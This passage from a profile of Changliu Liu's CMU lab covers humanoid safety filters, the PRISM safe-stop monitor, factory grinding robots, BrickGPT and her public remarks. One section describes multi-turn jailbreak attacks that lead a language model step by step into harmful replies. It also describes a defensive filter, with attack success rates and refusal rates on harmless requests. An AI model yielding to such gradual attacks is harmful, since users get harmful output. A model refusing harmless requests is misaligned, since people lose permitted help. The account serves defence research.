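SSA succeeded in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. Its 78% came in the hardest whole-body task, which had 50 moving obstacles. In that task, a control barrier function, which limits the index at all times rather than only near danger, succeeded in 85% of runs, as did a hybrid of it and SSA that Wei and Liu had proposed in 2019. The sliding mode algorithm, which makes a large correction for the most urgent danger, succeeded in only 47%. But with the robot's pelvis fixed and the same number of moving obstacles, it was the best of the five filters at 95%, compared with 82% for SSA and 48% for the control barrier function. The best filter therefore depends on the task, and Sun and colleagues tuned each filter for each task.

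The filters failed partly because a robot surrounded by obstacles must stay within many limits at once, and sometimes no command satisfies them all. The toolkit's filters also assumed that the motors could reach any requested speed immediately. A real G1 moved its arms and waist away from a person's hands, even when a remote operator told it to reach for the same object as the person. These were demonstrations, without success rates. Researchers have since used the toolkit for harsher tests. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) argues that average scores on ordinary tasks do not fully show how robust a filter is, and looks for cases in which the filters fail to keep the robot safe.

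### Can the robot stop?

An emergency stop is the usual last resort when a filter fails. On an arm bolted to the floor, it cuts the power and the arm stops. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse, possibly onto somebody. Its stop button therefore has to start a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable standing posture. Even that can be dangerous, for instance if the arms hit a table during the movement.

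Yifan Sun, a doctoral student in the lab, led a project with Siemens on predicting when such a stop will work. The university announced the project in September 2026 in the CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*. The resulting system, PRISM, estimates safe stoppability, the probability that if the fallback controller took over now, the robot would reach the standing posture within a time limit without falling, making a forbidden collision or pushing a joint past its limit. The estimate applies to one fallback controller and one known task.

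In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make this estimate. Each training example requires a complete stop, which would be slow and destructive on a real robot, so they copied recorded states into SPARK's simulator and ran the stops there. Most states are easy to classify, and the ones useful for training lie near the boundary between success and failure. PRISM starts with a few recordings and a rough network, finds where the network errs most, then samples new recordings densely there and sparsely elsewhere. It retrains the network and repeats the process.

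In the test task, a G1 picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it elsewhere and put it down. The table compares PRISM with sampling at regular intervals. The last two columns give the share of states the network classified correctly.

| Test | Sampling | Recordings | Simulated stops | Unsafe states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
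| Simulated robot | Regular | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulated robot | Regular | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot | Regular | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real robot | Regular | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

PRISM needed about 40% fewer simulated stops than regular sampling of the same recordings to reach similar accuracy on unsafe states. It also outperformed regular sampling with an equal number of stops, but that result is harder to interpret because PRISM drew on more recordings, which covered more varied behaviour. On the real robot, it missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm for 30% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues consider that a good trade-off, since a missed danger can destroy the robot. The real-robot test used five new recordings, but the correct answers again came from simulated stops,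 so the test measures how well the network predicts the simulator's results.

Most failures in this task were arm collisions while the legs stood still. When the researchers raised the floor's friction in simulation, the network recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. Sun and colleagues explain that on a grippy floor the feet cannot slip slightly to absorb sudden braking, so the robot tips over its feet, a type of fall that was new to the network.

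With its adjustable warning threshold at the most cautious setting, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but recognised only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, one of the levels in industrial safety standards. That claim seems premature, since the result comes from one simulated task and certification also covers hardware faults and how the system was developed.

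For now, PRISM warns a human operator. Sun expects robots to eventually use it themselves to avoid states from which they cannot stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) extends the idea by also training the stopping controller, once for each type of robot and without information about the robot's task.

### A safety filter for conversations

Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Liu applied the same control theory to language models. A model may refuse a harmful request made directly but comply when a user works towards it over several harmless-looking messages. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss this, much as a distance limit alone misses a robot arm that is still far from a hand but moving too fast to stop in time.

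*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026, treats a conversation as a system with a state. The state is a list of 768 numbers that summarises the exchange so far, and the user's next message is the control input. One neural network learns how each message changes the state. A second predicts whether the model's reply would be harmful, and training also penalises this second network when the next turn looks unsafe. Before a message reaches the model, a filter subtracts the predicted probability of the most likely harmless reply from that of a harmful one, and blocks the message if the result is too high. A robot's filter can replace a bad command with a safer one, but here the user supplies the input, so the filter can only block it.

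The researchers tested the filter against three kinds of multi-turn attack and measured what it cost ordinary users. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model:

| Measure | No filter | Standard filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, by kind | 40.5–45% | 12–36% | 4–18% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |
| Conversation quality, out of 10 (MT-Bench) | 7.96 | 7.90 | 7.42 |
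| Refusals, harmless requests (JailbreakBench) | 34% | 40% | 40% |
| Refusals, harmless requests (XSTest) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

The standard filter lowers performance only slightly but lets many attacks succeed. The strict filter stops most attacks but lowers the knowledge score by nearly 20 points, because it blocks many exam questions asked without any earlier conversation. With GPT-4o, the strict filter cut the attack success rate from 56.5–72.5% to 3.5–32.5%, while the conversation score fell from 9.35 to 8.77. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

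Hu and colleagues also prove that a conversation stays safe under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that their networks describe the conversation correctly and that the attacks used in training are the worst possible. Some attacks still succeed, so these assumptions do not fully hold. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, describes the filter as the closest published method to its own that has public code and follows a whole conversation.

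### What the guarantees depend on

The main objection to this research is that a proof of safety holds only if its assumptions are true. If an arm brakes more slowly than its model predicts, or if the sensors or the assumed limit on human movement are wrong, the robot can hit somebody even though the mathematics is correct. The lab concedes much of this, and the SPARK paper lists mismatch between model and robot among its unsolved problems.

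The lab has responded partly by building the uncertainty into the filter. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) uses a method that learns the robot's motion from data and estimates its own error. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated probability instead of with certainty, so it is weaker but better reflects the model's uncertainty. For sensors, Liu and colleagues have certified limits on the error that changes in an image can cause in a network's estimate of an object's position. With Scherer's group, they also flew ViSafe, a camera-based system that kept aircraft apart at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h. Surprising human behaviour is harder to handle because a bound on human movement that is certain to hold must allow for very fast movements, which leaves the robot little room to work. PRISM helps by checking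 whether the robot still has a safe way to stop.

Reachability analysis instead treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as a gust or a push. It finds all the states from which the disturbance can cause a collision whatever the controller does, and the rest are safe. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues at two Italian universities note that barrier functions, which are closely related to the safety index, have no general method of construction for complex robots. Reachability analysis, they add, computes the safe set directly and usually accounts for disturbances. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values for each of an arm's twelve variables would have 10²⁴ cells. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger systems, but without the formal guarantee.

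Another alternative, predictive shielding, simulates a backup controller at every step and switches to it unless the simulation ends safely. It needs no safety index, but long simulations can be too slow for real-time use. PRISM avoids that delay by running the simulations in advance and training a network on the results.

Liu's group now works on reachability too. In λ-Reachability, Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a G1 robot would later fall or be hit by a ball. In simulation, their method misclassified as safe 0.2% of the states that led to a fall on flat ground and 6% of the unsafe states in the ball test. When they pushed a real G1 and threw balls at it, those error rates rose to 20% and 31%. An older method had error rates of 45% and 72% on the real robot. For a network trained on the full outcome of every simulated run, which the researchers used as a best case,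 the rates were still 20% and 23%.

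## Factory projects, a company, awards and public statements

In a gas turbine, a transition duct carries hot gas from the combustion chamber to the turbine blades. Welding leaves raised beads of metal on the inside of the duct, and workers at Siemens Energy remove them mostly by hand. One duct often takes a skilled worker more than eight hours in an uncomfortable position. Liu's group spent several years building a robot for this job, and four of its members then founded a company to sell the technology.

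### Grinding inside a turbine duct

The money came from the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing (ARM) Institute, a Pittsburgh consortium funded by the US Department of Defense, with more than 450 companies, universities and public bodies as members. In the ARM Institute's *Five Questions with Instinct Robotics* (2025), Liu dates the first project to 2019. Her group worked with Siemens Corporate Technology, Siemens Energy and the Japanese robot maker Yaskawa to bring the group's planning and control algorithms to Siemens Energy's shop floor. A second grant in 2022 paid for further development and tests in industrial conditions.

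Some manufacturers already polish small parts with robots. Typically a robot arm holds the part against a stationary grinding machine, and somebody has to reprogram the arm for each new shape. A transition duct is too large to be held this way, so the tool has to go inside it.

This makes the motion hard to plan, because the tool must stay in contact with a curved surface while the rest of the arm keeps clear of the walls around it. Weiye Zhao, then a doctoral student in the lab, wrote a planner for such cases. It solves a series of convex problems, as does CFS, the planning algorithm from Liu's doctorate. His paper was a finalist for a student prize at a 2020 control conference, according to the Intelligent Control Lab's *News* page.

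The finished system has five parts, which the Intelligent Control Lab's *From Project Funding to a Solved Problem & New Start-Up* lists in this order:

1. Laser calibration aligns the robotic system.
2. Tool calibration establishes how the grinding tool sits relative to the robot.
3. Surface measurement finds the weld beads and the shape of the metal around them.
4. Path generation computes the arm's movement over the beads.
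5. Compliance control keeps the pressure on the metal even.

The last part is necessary because the first four always leave a small error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving the tool 1 mm too deep adds 50 newtons of force. An error of 0.2 mm too deep adds 10 newtons, and the tool may cut a groove. An error in the other direction lifts the tool off the bead. A compliant controller lets the tool give way in response to the force, so the robot can work well even when its map of the surface is slightly wrong.

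The team reports that the robot removed weld beads to within a millimetre of the intended height, and that its planner succeeded more often than every method they compared it with. The ARM Institute's *Project Highlight* (2025) repeats both results and the eight-hour figure in nearly the same words. All three claims come from the team or its funder, and no outside measurement backs them. Neither account gives the planner's success rate or how long the robot takes on a duct, so the time saved can't be calculated from the eight hours the manual job takes.

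### Instinct Robotics

Zhao (chief executive), Tianhao Wei (chief operating officer), Rui Chen (chief technology officer) and Liu (chief scientist) founded Instinct Robotics. Zhao, Wei and Chen did their doctoral work in Liu's lab, and Chen was still finishing his doctorate when the company raised its first money. According to the Pittsburgh Technology Council's *RIDC Signs New Tenant at Mill 19*, the investment firm Valor Equity Partners led a seed round worth several million dollars. The company took a five-year lease on 3,000 square feet at Mill 19, a manufacturing research hub on the site of a former Pittsburgh steel mill. RIDC, the building's landlord, dates the news to August 2025 in *Instinct Robotics leases space at Mill 19* (2025).

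The company sells what it calls "scan and plan". A robot scans a new part, plans its own path and does the work without being programmed for that shape. Liu told the ARM Institute that the software combines perception and planning with force control learned through reinforcement learning. The company's first market is grinding, deburring and polishing, especially in factories that make many different parts in small numbers, where programming a conventional robot might take longer than the robot would need to finish the batch.

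In August 2025 Zhao said the next step was to run pilots with local and international manufacturers and hire engineers. *Changliu Liu*, an award profile of her by Innovators Under 35, says Instinct already has orders from large manufacturers, including Siemens Energy. From December 2025 to February 2026, the company advertised for someone to operate robots from 4 to 10 in the evening (Instinct Robotics, *Robot Operator*, 2025). These details suggest an early-stage company with at least one serious customer, but they don't show how well the robots perform in daily production, and Instinct has given no figures for this.

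Besides its grinding project, Liu's team helped fit a face mask production line into shipping containers, with raw material going in at one end and packed pallets coming out at the other. The award profile describes two such systems, each with four robot arms, that can produce a pallet of masks per hour. In 2022, the lab showed President Joe Biden its work on human-robot collaboration when he visited Mill 19.

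### Designing with bricks

In newer research, Liu's group automates the design of an object as well as the robot's work on it, using Lego bricks as a cheap stand-in for industrial parts. The bricks have standard shapes, but the robot must put each one in the right place with the right force, and a badly designed model falls apart.

BrickGPT turns a written description, such as "a chair with a high back", into a list of bricks and their positions. Ava Pun, Kangle Deng, Ruixuan Liu, Deva Ramanan, Changliu Liu and Jun-Yan Zhu presented it in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (2025). The paper won the Marr Prize, the best-paper award at that year's International Conference on Computer Vision.

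The researchers started with a small language model, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. They trained it on more than 47,000 stable brick structures with captions, which represent over 28,000 different objects. Each brick is a short line of text that gives its size and position. A language model normally predicts the next word, and this one predicts the next brick:

1. The model proposes a brick.
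2. A program checks that the brick is of a permitted type, lies inside the building area (a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 units) and does not overlap another brick. If it fails, the model proposes again.
3. When the design is complete, a second program calculates whether it will stand up.
4. If it won't, the program finds the earliest unstable brick, deletes it and everything placed after it, and lets the model continue from there.

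Step 2 can check each brick as it comes, much like a safety filter. Stability is different because an unfinished model may need later bricks to stay up, as half an arch does. Checking stability after every brick would rule out such designs, so the full calculation comes at the end.

The stability check treats the model as a problem in statics. Every brick has a weight, and its neighbours push and pull on it through the studs. The program looks for a set of forces that balances every brick, with no net force and no tendency to turn. It then compares the strongest pull on each brick with the most friction between the studs can hold. If friction can hold 1 newton (an invented figure) and balance needs a pull of 0.4 newtons, the brick scores 0.6. A brick scores zero if it needs more than friction can hold, or if no set of forces balances it.

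With this procedure, 98.8% of the generated designs were stable. Without step 4, only 24% were, so most of the success comes from the physics calculation and not from what the language model learned about structures. The 98.8% was calculated with the same force analysis that guides the corrections, so the score would not reveal an error in the analysis's assumptions about friction. The researchers built some of the designs, by hand and with robots, but far fewer than they generated. BrickGPT is limited to a few basic brick shapes and 21 categories of object.

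### Two arms and a competition

Building the designs usually takes two arms. Pressing a brick onto an overhang can snap the overhang off unless something supports it from below, and sometimes one arm has to pass a brick to the other. The arms share a small space, so they can collide.

The simplest way to prevent collisions is to move one arm at a time, but this leaves the other idle. *APEX-MR* (2025), by Philip Huang, Ruixuan Liu and others, with Changliu Liu and Jiaoyang Li, starts with such a plan and works out which steps depend on each other. One arm must wait if the other is still in its way or has not yet placed a brick it needs. Otherwise both can move, and a delay to one arm does not invalidate the plan. On average, this cut assembly time by 48% compared with moving one arm at a time, and by 36% compared with a method that keeps the two arms synchronized. The researchers then used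 the planner on two real arms with ordinary Lego bricks.

*Prompt-to-Product*, which appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* in 2026, combines the design software with the two-armed builder to turn a typed request into a physical model. *BrickCraft-Duo* (2026) is about teaching two arms separate skills that they can combine in long assemblies. Outside brick building, the group won first prize, worth $60,000, in the packing track of a competition for two-armed robots at a 2025 robotics conference.

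When Carnegie Mellon opened its Robotics Innovation Center in February 2026, the lab showed visitors a wheeled humanoid pressing bricks together. Ruixuan Liu told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* ("Robots go to work," 2026) that a robot has to decide when to press and how hard, and that learning this prepares it to assemble cars, computers or gearboxes. That transfer is still mostly unproven. Bricks are rigid and identical and snap into place, while a factory robot may also have to handle cables, screws and parts that vary.

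The RoCo Challenge tests how well robots can do this kind of work. Its organisers use assembly to measure dexterity, understanding of physics, planning over many steps and the ability to cope with new situations. An earlier RoCo benchmark had robots build a gearbox, which requires two arms, tight tolerances and recovery from mistakes. The second challenge took place at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference in Pittsburgh. According to the RoCo Challenge website, teams submitted proposals in June and competed in simulation until the end of August, when the organisers chose finalists to work with real robots at the conference.

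The Intelligent Control Lab reports that the event had 55 teams, two tracks, and tolerances of half a stud. Lego studs are 8 mm apart, so the tolerance was at most 4 mm. The lab's account of the results focuses on precision, the move from simulation to real machines, and what general-purpose robot models have yet to learn. Precise assembly was therefore still a weak point of these models in 2026. The two-stage format suits the problem well, because simulation errors in friction and part position that hardly matter when a robot tidies a table can make it miss a stud.

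### Awards and present post

Besides the CAREER award, Liu has won six main individual awards since she came to Carnegie Mellon, most of them for work on people and robots in factories.

| Year | Award | Reason or project |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Amazon Research Award | Motion planning for efficient and provably safe interaction between people and robots |
| 2023 | ARM Champion Award | Service to the ARM Institute and US manufacturing beyond what membership requires |
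| 2024 | Young Investigator Award, International Symposium on Flexible Automation | Robot control for safe, efficient collaboration in flexible manufacturing |
| 2024 | Innovators Under 35, China | Use of generative AI in product design and prototyping |
| 2025 | Early Academic Career Award, IEEE Robotics and Automation Society | Robot control and learning for safe, efficient collaboration |
| 2025 | Outstanding Young Researcher Award in robotics, International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) | Provably safe control and efficient collaboration in manufacturing, logistics and automated driving |

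The Intelligent Control Lab's *Changliu Receives RAS Early Academic Career Award* gives the reason for the IEEE award. Lindahl (2025) reported for the university that the IFAC award committee chose Liu for her long series of papers on human-robot collaboration. Liu received the IFAC award in Paris in July 2025.

Liu was an assistant professor in July 2019 and an associate professor by July 2025, but the university's and the lab's pages don't list the date of the promotion. The Robotics Institute is part of what is now the Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science. Carnegie Mellon University uses that name on its website, and the school's magazine, The Link, published *Inside CMU's Robotics Innovation Center* (2026) under it. Some university pages, including Liu's biography, still say "School of Computer Science".

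She is an associate editor of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Journal of Dynamic Systems, Measurement and Control* and held the same position at *Mechatronics* in 2023 and 2024. Her biography on the Intelligent Control Lab website lists three graduate courses: provably safe robotics, taught five times between 2019 and 2025; adaptive control and reinforcement learning, taught four times from 2020 to 2022; and advanced control for robots, taught in autumn 2024. There is also a free online course on neural network verification.

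### What she has said about robot safety

In July 2019, half a year after she arrived in Pittsburgh, Liu gave an interview to the blog of Robotiq, a company that makes equipment for cobots. Cole (2019), in *The Cobot Experience*, asked her about robots with human-like intelligence. "We are worried that robots are not smart at all," she answered with a laugh. She said cobots at the time were safe only because their makers had kept them slower and less capable than ordinary industrial robots. In her view, users should not expect too much of cobots or be afraid of them.

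She distinguished interactive safety, which avoids collisions as SSA does, from intrinsic safety, which limits the force of any collisions that still happen. She called the international standards for cobots "very important" because they specify how much speed and force a robot may have when it touches somebody in a given situation. The danger also depends on the task, since an arm carrying a blade is more dangerous than one carrying small plastic parts.

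She also predicted that cobots would be a good solution for another 20 or 30 years, until sometime between about 2039 and 2049, when more versatile robots could do the whole job without people. In the meantime, she expected cobots to learn from their human colleagues. The forecast is unusual for a researcher whose main subject was collaboration, but it is consistent with her later work, since the grinding robot already does its job without a human partner.

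In August 2025, Liu gave the ARM Institute three reasons why factories were slow to adopt AI. Many American factories still run on paper and old machines with few sensors, so they have no data to train a model on. Manufacturing also lacks general models that work out of the box. And nobody has a clear way to certify that an AI system is reliable enough for a task where safety is at stake. She advised companies to start where a mistake does little harm, for example with cameras that look for defects on one production line.

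Certification connects her two research subjects, because proving properties of a neural network is one possible basis for a certificate. She had given a talk on certifying AI in robots at the University of Windsor in November 2024. Better verification tools would remove only part of the obstacle she described, though, because a certificate has to cover the whole machine.

In 2026 she spoke more directly about injury. "We see that humanoids can hurt people," she said in September, in a CMU Robotics Institute article about PRISM, her lab's system for predicting whether a humanoid can stop safely. The lab watches popular online videos of humanoids falling over or running into things, including one in which a robot accidentally kicked a child, who was not seriously hurt. She also discussed robot safety on CNN that month.

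This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2019 she was talking about slow arms bolted to a bench, which cannot fall on people. Her concern has since widened from trained workers beside a known machine to anyone who may meet a robot or a chatbot, and the titles of her talks reflect the change. In 2021 and 2022 most of them concerned collaborative robots or the verification of networks. Her keynote at a large robotics conference in May 2025 was called "Steering Towards Safe Human-AI Interactions", and the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title begins with generative AI and robots entering daily life. In 2026 she spoke at the University of Notre Dame on scaling robot safety "in the Age of Humanoids and Generative AI", and on humanoids again at a Siemens conference on cybersecurity.

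In her published interviews, Liu gives no view on whether governments should regulate AI, or on the risks that some researchers expect from AI far more capable than today's. She supports technical standards and certificates for particular machines and tasks. Her 2019 remark about robots that were not smart enough comes closest to addressing those risks, but it described the robots of that time.
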